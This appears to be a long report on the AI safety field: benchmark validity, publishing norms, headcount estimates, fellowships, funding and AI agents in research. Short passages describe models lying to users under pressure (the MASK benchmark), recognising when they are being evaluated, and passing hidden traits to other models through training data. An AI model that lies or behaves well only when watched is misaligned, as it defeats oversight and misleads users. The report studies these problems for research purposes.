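Invalid benchmarks matter especially in safety research, because a company can use a rising score as evidence that its models are getting safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether rising scores reflect more than a general rise in ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into one capabilities score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score.

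Several safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. One was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Models with more knowledge tend to do better on it, so a developer could get a higher score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The study calls it safetywashing to present such a gain as progress on safety. Other benchmarks, including some that test whether a model flatters its user, had little or no positive correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

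The method can mislead in both directions. A benchmark full of random errors would have almost no correlation with capability but would still be a poor safety test. A high correlation may arise partly because developers give their most capable models the most safety training, and a property that improves with capability can still matter a great deal. The study concludes that safety researchers contribute most by working on problems that more capable models will not solve on their own.

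Some of the same researchers later tried to build a better test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then put it under pressure to say something else. They counted a model as lying if it contradicted its earlier answer, and as mistaken if it gave a wrong answer both times. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, a difference that TruthfulQA can hide.

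Even a well-designed safety test may fail if the model can tell it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would score well without being safe. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people.

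### Publishing safety research without formal review

Safety researchers submit papers to the main conferences, but they also publish on company websites and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Moderators there decide who may post or which posts to promote, and readers vote and comment. Nobody has to review a post before it appears.

Critics say votes are a poor substitute for review. Readers who share an author's assumptions may upvote a well-written argument without checking its mathematics, and a difficult technical post may never be read by an expert. A conference at least guarantees that a few people will read each paper. Forum posts also reach fewer people outside the safety community, since researchers there rarely search or cite them.

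Defenders reply that forums are quicker, welcome unfinished ideas and negative results, and suit arguments about future systems that nobody can yet test. They can also question what peer review adds. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the repeats. Nine of the papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious faults in method.

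The response to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, shows both a strength and a weakness of checking work after it is published. About two months after the forecast appeared, a physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of its timeline model, including the equations and code. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and made corrections. Few conference reviewers would have spent as much time on a submission, but many people had already read the forecast before the critique appeared.

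Conference review is noisy, so skipping it probably does little to make a safety paper less accurate, provided that experts still read and criticise the work. Skipping it is a bigger problem for outsiders. ICLR says one purpose of review is to help non-experts know which research to trust, and a legislator or a rival company cannot easily judge whether the people who voted for a post understood it. Researchers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by posting early and submitting to a conference later.

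### What this says about the researchers

Whether a conference accepts or rejects one paper is weak evidence of its author's ability. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, reviewers rejected a quarter of the papers in the top tenth by quality. A paper at the acceptance line had a 40% chance of getting in. If its authors submitted it to three such conferences in turn, it would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting into at least one. A long list of publications may therefore reflect persistence and a large team as well as talent.

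Reviewers' scores also do not identify the most influential work. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores did get more citations, so reviewers could tell weak papers from decent ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the field should put less weight on publications at top conferences when judging researchers. Authors are not much better at judging their own work. In a 2021 NeurIPS survey, co-authors disagreed in about a third of cases over which of their joint papers was better.

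A researcher's long publication record is more informative than the decision on a single paper, because luck partly evens out over many papers. But if nobody has tried to reproduce those papers, their results may still be wrong. Many of the people who build frontier models have no public record to examine.

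## How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed count found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people working on AI safety in September 2025. Adding growth since then and people the count probably missed gives roughly 1,400 to 2,200 at the end of 2026. Including university researchers who publish on safety without belonging to a safety organisation could bring the total to almost 3,000. Counting only the technical safety teams at the leading companies could give fewer than 100. The estimates vary this much mainly because people disagree about what counts as safety work.

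### Adding up the organisations

The figure of 1,100 comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese's update of his 2022 count. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at each one's FTEs from its website and other public information. He estimated 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. Readers found mistakes, including a group he had listed twice, and the revised estimates are 604 and 500.

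Most of these organisations are tiny, and more than half of the technical ones had five FTEs or fewer. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50 technical FTEs, Anthropic 40, the evaluator METR 31 and Google DeepMind 30. The non-technical list includes think tanks, campaign groups and regulators, and its largest entry is the European AI Office, also with 50. At least 135 of the 1,100 (about an eighth) worked for government bodies, so somewhat fewer than 1,100 people were working on safety outside government.

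In 2022 McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). If technical FTEs doubled in three years, they grew by 26% a year (2^(1/3) = 1.26). But the exponential curve he fitted to 2010 to 2025 gave only 21% a year, or a doubling about every three years and eight months.

Both rates are somewhat off. To reconstruct the past, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025, so his data show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was founded. This overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. Someone who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese accepted the point. The 26% figure overstates growth because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

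The apparent fivefold rise in non-technical work is even less reliable. An early version of the 2022 count put 93 people in this category, but one reader argued for about 55. Two of the listed organisations seemed to have no full-time research staff, and a large think tank on the list worked mostly on other subjects. McAleese removed the two organisations, cut some other figures and added a group of researchers he had overlooked, which brought the count back to about 100.

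### Who the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the technical list, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety, some of them more or less full-time, without using that label or joining such an organisation. The researcher also noted that several Chinese groups were missing, and put the center's technical staff at 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

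Some errors are overcounts. McAleese listed 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone at the centre guessed that only a quarter of its work concerned the governance of the most advanced AI.

The low company figures surprised several readers. McAleese gave OpenAI 15 technical FTEs and Meta five. He worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that spent all their time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If 100 engineers at a company each spend one day a week on safety, they amount to 20 FTEs, but an outsider who looks for safety teams will find none of them.

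Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese put the number of technical safety researchers active in 2016 at fewer than 50, but by 2025 he had raised it to over 100. The reader suggested that each new count adds people who had already been working in the field for years, and that if this continues, the true number for 2025 is 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's figure.

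That correction is probably too big if it rests on the revisions alone. McAleese added organisations, which supports the reader's explanation, but he also changed his assumption about how they grow. In the 2022 model, each organisation started with one person and added staff steadily, while in the 2025 model each had its full size from the start. That change alone would have raised the 2016 figure. The missing academics and company staff are better evidence of an undercount, but they don't show how large it is.

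### Safety staff at four companies

The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety. These figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an item on an AI news site, which reports her estimate.

Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role. A company could reasonably count only alignment researchers, or also include red-teamers, who attack a model to find out how it fails, and trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abusive users and harmful content. Companies also differ widely from the average. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

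McAleese's figures for the same four companies are much lower. He counted 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus 20 people working on governance at the first two, and did not list xAI. Olson's total is about three and a half times as high. For OpenAI alone, Olson's figure is eight times McAleese's (200 against 25). Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the gap, so they probably counted different kinds of work, or one of them was badly wrong about OpenAI.

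Whether the number of safety staff is rising or falling can even depend on how narrowly safety is defined. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was referring to people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness", which would exclude someone who blocks scams or removes abusive images. OpenAI could lose half of its AGI safety staff and still increase its total safety staff by hiring more people for that other work.

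### What researchers publish

In July 2026 a small team published a count based on papers, which avoids having to decide which organisations belong to the field. It covered all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

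- AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and on misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which took in everything else

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Papers on anything else | Safety as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
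| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers more than doubled each year on average, while the number of other papers grew by about 27% a year. Safety papers' share of the total rose fastest between 2023 and 2024. Most papers at the 2024 conferences were written after the release of ChatGPT, when many researchers began to study language models and therefore how they fail.

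Some of the rise from nine papers to 999 may reflect a change of vocabulary, but the rise is too large for relabelling to explain most of it. A researcher who once called a project "robustness" might now write "safety" in the abstract, and a classifier given only the title and abstract could count the second version and not the first. The team admits that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is unclear, and has published its instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check them.

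Four topics account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers. Interpretability has 657 papers, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) 298, and red-teaming 286. Work on several of these topics, including alignment training, also makes models more useful as products.

Some topics that are very important to safety organisations hardly appear in conference papers. The classifier found nine papers on AI control and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Much of this work is published as preprints, company reports or forum posts, so a count of conference papers misses it.

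The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link for five of the nine papers in 2019, and for 150 (16%) of the 954 papers in 2026 whose text it could obtain. The number of papers with a known link grew about thirtyfold, while the number without one grew from four to 804.

These figures understate the role of the safety organisations. The search covered only first-page affiliations and the opening part of the acknowledgments, and it could not find organisations missing from the list. If new organisations appeared faster than the team added them, the fall would look steeper than it was. Nine papers are also too few for a reliable starting point. Still, most of the recent growth in safety publishing seems to have come from researchers outside the organisations McAleese counted, so his method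 may miss a larger part of the field each year.

Company researchers appear on many papers that someone else led. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 safety papers but led only 42. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. An organisation's staff page would not list the outside students and academics who did much of the work on these joint papers.

### Broader estimates

Earlier estimates were very uncertain. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The estimate drew on AI Watch, a volunteer-style database of people and organisations in the field, last updated in May 2023. One critic who checked the database in 2022 found that it was missing whole organisations and several established researchers.

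Academia is the main reason to think that the true number is higher. Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that universities contribute a large share of safety research even though few academics call their work that. McAleese has come to a similar view. When a forum user asked in 2024 whether anyone had updated the 2022 count, he suggested adding 28% a year, the growth rate in his first model, which would have given about 580 people. But he suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, and that the real number "could be much higher".

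Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that there were 2,000 to 3,500 full-time AI safety researchers in 2025. The site's automated fact-check found that the cited source only partly supports this figure. The source refers to "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks, some of whom do not focus on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain influence or resources against people's wishes. The broader count would include someone who works on AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example.

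### Reconciling the counts

At 21% growth a year, McAleese's September 2025 total would be 1.27 times as large by December 2026, fifteen months later (1.21^1.25 = 1.27). The calculation below uses the same rate for non-technical work, for lack of a better one. It applies the undercount correction only to technical work, because the known errors in the non-technical list go in both directions.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
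|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 × 1.27 = 762 | 500 × 1.27 = 635 | about 1,400 |
| Technical count 50% too low | 900 × 1.27 = 1,143 | 635 | about 1,800 |
| Technical count 100% too low | 1,200 × 1.27 = 1,524 | 635 | about 2,200 |

The growth rate makes little difference over such a short time. Using 26% instead of 21% adds only about 70 people to the first total. The size of the undercount matters far more, and it has the weakest evidence behind it.

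Conference papers provide a separate estimate of how many people are missing from McAleese's list. NeurIPS had roughly 22,000 technical reviewers in 2025, which can serve as a proxy for the size of the active research community. If the share of researchers working on safety matches the 8.3% share of papers on safety, about 1,800 of them work on it. Since 84% of recent safety papers had no known link to a safety organisation or funder, about 1,540 of those researchers would be outsiders. Adding them to the uncorrected total of 1,400 gives about 2,900. If these outsiders spend only half their time on safety, they add 770 FTEs instead, for a total of about 2,200.

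This second method is crude because it assumes that a safety paper takes as much work as any other paper. It may also count some university groups twice, since they appear on McAleese's list but perhaps not on the paper team's. Still, it suggests that the higher corrections to McAleese's count are plausible.

The answer still depends on the definition:

| Who counts as working on AI safety | Date | Number |
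|---|---|---|
| Technical safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by McAleese's count | September 2025 | 85 |
| Full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, by Olson's count | March 2026 | About 373 |
| Technical FTEs at known safety organisations | September 2025 | About 600 |
| Technical and non-technical FTEs at known safety organisations | September 2025 | About 1,100 |
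| The same, with growth added | December 2026 | About 1,400 |
| The same, with the undercount correction as well | December 2026 | 1,800–2,200 |
| Known safety organisations, with growth, plus outside authors of safety papers | December 2026 | 2,200–2,900 |

For most purposes, a fair estimate is about 2,000 people, give or take several hundred. The number trying to stop advanced AI from escaping human control is lower, though no count isolates that group. The total is higher if it covers all research that might make AI models less harmful, and it then also depends on whether to include work on fairness and truthfulness, which the paper puts in separate classes.

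### Safety compared with capabilities

Estimates of the ratio between safety and capabilities researchers vary even more, because both numbers are uncertain. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compared about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of one to 1,000. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high. He would count only people who advance the state of the art, which excludes most people who apply existing methods to new problems.

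Olson's figures imply about 28 other employees for each safety worker at the four companies. The other employees include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so this is not the ratio of capabilities to safety research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in openings for go-to-market roles, which involve selling a product and helping customers use it. Hiring salespeople lowers a company's percentage of safety staff without adding any capabilities research.

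Workforce statistics have the same weakness. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures often lump together AI-related roles that need different skills. It therefore estimates AI development jobs in the United States separately. This estimate is a better basis for comparison than a count of all jobs that mention AI, though many developers presumably build ordinary products rather than trying to make the leading models more capable.

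Among conference papers for 2026, 999 counted as safety papers and 10,980 did not, a ratio of one to 11. The count uses a generous definition of safety, and the other papers include work on fairness and truthfulness, as well as theory that may never make a model more capable.

The most relevant comparison for safety may be with the people who build frontier models. If there are 2,000 to 10,000 of them and 760 to 1,520 technical safety researchers, there are between 1.3 and 13 builders for each safety researcher. Even at the low end of this range, the two groups would not be evenly matched, because most safety researchers work outside the companies, without access to the newest models and with far less computing power.

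Whether safety work is catching up with capabilities work depends on which figures one compares. One reader of McAleese's analysis compared his figure of 21% annual growth with the growth of the AI companies. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and the reader guessed that capabilities work as a whole was growing by 30 to 40% a year. In the conference data, however, the number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of other papers.

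Both could be true, because safety may be gaining ground among academics while the companies add other staff faster than the dedicated safety organisations add researchers. Mentat mentions a report, from the same week as Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. Its safety staff would have to grow at the same rate to keep their share. Growth at universities only partly makes up for a falling share inside the companies, because an academic paper on interpretability does not replace a safety researcher who can examine an unreleased model.

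### Comparisons with other fields

Counts of people working on AI safety and on climate change cover different kinds of work, though people often compare them to show how small the AI safety field is. Britain had an estimated 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, and renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide, but these totals include people who install solar panels or maintain wind turbines. The AI safety figures cover research, policy and advocacy, and leave out most of the security engineers and content moderators who apply safety measures every day. A fair comparison would either compare safety researchers with climate scientists and policy analysts, or include practical work in both fields.

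The Apollo programme, another popular comparison, employed about 400,000 people, most of whom built and operated hardware to meet a clear goal. McAleese cited it as one extreme and Isaac Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone, as the other. He preferred to compare AI safety with other recent technical projects that had a specific aim, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem.

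The evidence for this is thin. McAleese got the staff numbers for those projects from ChatGPT with web search, and we can't tell from a list of famous successes how often a few thousand people worked on a hard problem and failed. One reader replied that even if a few thousand people might be enough, having too few would be much worse than having too many.

Comparing headcounts also assumes that more people produce more useful work. In 2022 McAleese tested part of this assumption on Alignment Forum posts, using Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly researchers publish. In his version, the number of people who write *x* posts in six months is 80 ÷ *x*^2.3. About 80 people write one post, 16 write two and six write three. If the field doubles and the pattern stays the same, each group doubles and so does the number of posts.

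Doubling the number of AI safety jobs would not necessarily double progress. McAleese noted that extra researchers help most when they can split a problem into parts and work on them separately. Testing a hundred models for a known fault is easy to divide up, but finding the first convincing way to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors may not be. A few exceptional researchers could contribute more to that problem than another thousand people.

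## What limits the growth of AI safety research

AI safety research attracts far more applicants than it can take in. It mainly lacks experienced people to supervise newcomers and choose which projects to fund. Money is much easier to find than it was a few years ago, although most of it comes from one foundation. Researchers outside AI companies also have less computing power and cannot study the newest models before release. AI agents can do some of a junior researcher's work, but someone has to check it, and the same agents help people make AI more capable.

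### From a first course to a first job

Many newcomers start with a short course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that grew out of reading groups at Cambridge, had 400 people on its first AI safety course in 2022 and reports having trained over 10,000 by 2026. Engineers can follow this with ARENA, a free bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists dozens of programmes, including ARENA.

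The next step is usually a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project for a few months. SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can combine it with a degree or a job. MATS is full-time, mostly in Berkeley and London, and provides housing and a stipend. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the others against written criteria. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5%, compared with 33% in summer 2022. Fellows can later apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, with a recent success rate of roughly 80%, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

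Frontier developers run fellowships too. Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that its researchers propose. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot programme in April, with mentors from its own staff. The table shows what the organisers and Larkin report, including figures from Kairos, which runs SPAR.

| Programme | Length | Applications and places | Support | Later careers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
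| SPAR | Three months, part-time | 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier | Mentoring | — | Kairos |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | About 2,200 applicants, 120 offers (summer 2026) | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing (winter 2027) | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | MATS |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | Over 2,000 applications, about 1.6% accepted | Stipend, about $15,000 of computing a month | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Anthropic; Larkin for applications |
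| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | — | Stipend, computing support | First group finishes in February 2027 | OpenAI |

MATS selects people who are already able and keen, and some would have found safety jobs anyway, so the career figures do not show how much difference the programmes made. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and mostly reached successful alumni, but the answers suggest that a fellowship is valuable partly as a credential.

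### Applicants and jobs

Fellowships now train people faster than the field has been creating jobs. According to an April 2026 review of hiring needs, based on three years of posts and documents, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships this year. That is about as many as now work in the whole field. If a field of 2,000 people grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese estimated for technical work, it adds about 420 jobs, or one for every five or six fellowship graduates.

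The real ratio is probably lower, because some people complete several fellowships, some are still students, and departures create vacancies. Even so, the 75% that MATS reports for its alumni is unlikely to hold for every programme. If 75% of 2,000 graduates stayed in the field, it would grow by 1,500 people in a year.

Experienced professionals also struggle to get jobs in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with people trying to move into the field from areas such as law, technology and government. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet employers left some posts empty for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these candidates came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than usual.

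Employers also complained that some applicants could not discuss the experience on their own résumés, and that some with impressive careers did badly in work trials. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Several employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, and three said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field.

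Programmes also lose good applicants. Several fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, is one of a few programmes that do better. It has seven versions of its rejection letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach.

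Policy jobs have further restrictions. Some governments hire only citizens, and most of the work is in a few capitals. Employers want people who know how a law or regulation gets made, which is hard to learn without working in government.

### Supervisors and managers

Jobs go unfilled despite the many applicants, and the best explanation is a shortage of people to supervise new staff. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and many described this problem. An organisation with four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors can employ only 12 juniors, however much money it has, until it finds another supervisor. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and rely on references from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would waste senior researchers' time.

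These are impressions from a small group, and MATS has an interest in the result because it trains researchers and asks for donations. Its own programme does support the finding, however. It needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and although plenty of people offer, it considers few of them suitable and accepted only 27% for winter 2026. The shortage doesn't explain every case. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

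Managers are scarce too. A good research manager does not need to be an outstanding researcher, but fellowships mostly select for research skill, so they produce few people who want to run a team or an office. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, although it already ran SPAR and supported university groups. It then raised $50 million before it had the staff to spend it, and is now hiring for ten roles.

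The mentor shortage also affects what newcomers learn. Employers now mostly want what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly test ideas within an existing line of research. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts the projects and mentors at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme, treating each project as a bet on what will matter. Mentors usually choose the projects, so fellows are more likely to learn to extend someone else's idea than to start a new line of research.

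### Computing power and access to models

Fellows often have more computing power than academics. MATS gives each fellow $24,000 for computing over 12 weeks, or $400 per working day, while most academic AI researchers in the survey described earlier had no budget for cloud computing. But company researchers have much more. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, six times the MATS allowance.

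Safety research is also limited by access to unreleased models, which is hard to buy. OpenAI's fellows get credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Some safety work can only happen inside a company. For example, staff have to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and they test each change on the system customers will use.

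Researchers outside AI companies are limited by their lack of access to the companies' models and training data. In one study, Anthropic fellows took a model with a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Harmful traits passed between models in the same way, but only if both had started from the same base model. An outside researcher could repeat this experiment with a freely available model, but would need a company's own models and training data to find out whether the same thing happens when the company trains its next product.

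### How philanthropic money reaches researchers

Foundations and wealthy donors that fund safety research employ grantmakers to choose projects. A grantmaker may invite proposals (a single call can bring in 500) or think of a project and look for someone to lead it. The grantmaker then asks former colleagues about the applicants, consults experts on the plan, and writes up the case for a senior colleague or donor to approve. Some grants come with conditions, such as a target the project must meet to receive more money.

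A general shortage of money is probably not what limits AI safety research, though individual projects still fail to get funding. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. That is about $500,000 for each person in the field, many of whom already have salaries from companies or governments.

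Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. To distribute $1 billion a year, they would each have to place an average of $17 million to $33 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to place more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the new hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Coefficient was recruiting grantmakers and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so neither organization is a neutral source, though Coefficient has little reason to exaggerate its inability to spend money.

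Hiring more grantmakers quickly is difficult because the best candidates are often senior people whom research organisations also need. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four grantmakers to ten. Both would struggle to grow much faster without lowering their standards.

### The risk of depending on a few donors

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. In the count of conference papers described earlier, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy and only 10 credited the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. The count may understate its importance, because some of its money reaches researchers through other organisations. For example, the non-profit FAR.AI awards research grants with money that, according to its *Grantmaking* page, came from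 a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant.

When one funder is this large, its staff changes can disrupt the whole field. Open Philanthropy's three technical AI safety grantmakers all left in 2021, and for a time nobody was clearly in charge of the area, according to *New roles on my team*. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did a charitable fund that many safety projects relied on. Having a large funder was useful in that emergency, but Open Philanthropy had only one person, a new grantmaker, available to handle the technical grants. That person worked full-time on rescue grants until about late January 2023.

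A dominant funder's preferences also affect which projects get funded. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds excellent projects that Good Ventures, its main donor, chooses not to support. Those projects need another funder, but smaller funders also change their plans. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had funded fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, but took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

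AI companies may soon become a much larger source of money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies have gone public. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year. Anthropic has since gone public, though promised shares can take years to turn into grants.

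This would make the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the success of AI companies. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate that the chance of this was 10%, but thought the true chance was higher. Chen suspects that existing donors have also invested heavily in AI, so their giving could fall at the same time. Another commenter replied that a crash might slow AI development, which would make safety funding less urgent.

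Conflicts of interest may be a more lasting problem. A researcher who depends on donations from Anthropic shareholders may hesitate to publish something that could hurt the share price. Donating through an independent fund would reduce this pressure, but only if the fund had other sources of income.

### Researchers who move to the companies

Companies recruit directly from the programmes that train safety researchers. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows, and if over 35% of them joined the company, it gained more than 70 people. McAleese counted only 40 technical safety staff there in September 2025. There is no reliable count of how many researchers move each way between companies, universities and non-profits.

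The best argument for joining a company is that research done there is more likely to affect a real product. An Anthropic fellow helped develop a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic calls this work a key part of the safeguards it later put on its models. An academic could have invented the same method but would have had to persuade a company to adopt it. Company researchers also still help outsiders. For example, many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

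The main argument against safety researchers joining AI companies is that outside organisations lose the people who are hardest to replace. When a senior academic leaves, several students may lose their supervisor. Evaluators and government institutes need people who understand frontier models but do not work for the companies that build them. 80,000 Hours notes that many early staff of the first government AI safety institutes came from non-profits, often after gaining experience through grant-funded work. A company can also decide what its researchers publish and move them to other work.

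Better pay and conditions can keep some researchers outside AI companies. MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months that pay $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on computing, though it takes at most 30 people a year. Researchers also leave companies when they can get funding. Two researchers leaving a major lab started a safety organisation with a grant from Coefficient, and a grantmaker there thinks they would probably have taken other jobs if the grant decision had come later.

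### Whether AI agents can replace scarce researchers

AI agents do a large share of research work at the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and estimated that in October they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. Both companies measured AI research in general, so the figures do not measure how well agents do safety research.

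AI agents are least able to replace senior staff, who are also the hardest to find. MATS concluded from its interviews that senior engineers can spot bad AI-written code and get the agent to fix it, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. That would reduce the demand for supervision, but it would also remove jobs in which juniors learn to supervise.

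Human judgement limits how much AI agents can speed up safety research. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week running experiments and 40% deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If agents cut the time for experiments by nine-tenths, the same work takes 6% + 40% = 46% of a week, so the researcher gets about 2.2 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.46).

Capabilities researchers can also use these agents to write code, prepare data and run experiments. They may gain more, because their results are usually easier to check. If judgement takes only 20% of a capabilities researcher's week, the agents would multiply their output by about 3.6 (1 ÷ 0.28). Safety research would then speed up but still fall further behind capabilities research.

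Some safety projects also produce tools that others could misuse. Anthropic fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of flaws in blockchain programs and, separately, two previously unknown flaws. The work showed defenders that such attacks could already be profitable, but an attacker could build similar agents. Agents would help safety research catch up only if safety researchers got more of them, and more computing power to run them, than capabilities researchers did. Each frontier developer decides how to divide these resources among its own staff.

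## How an AI company regulates its own safety

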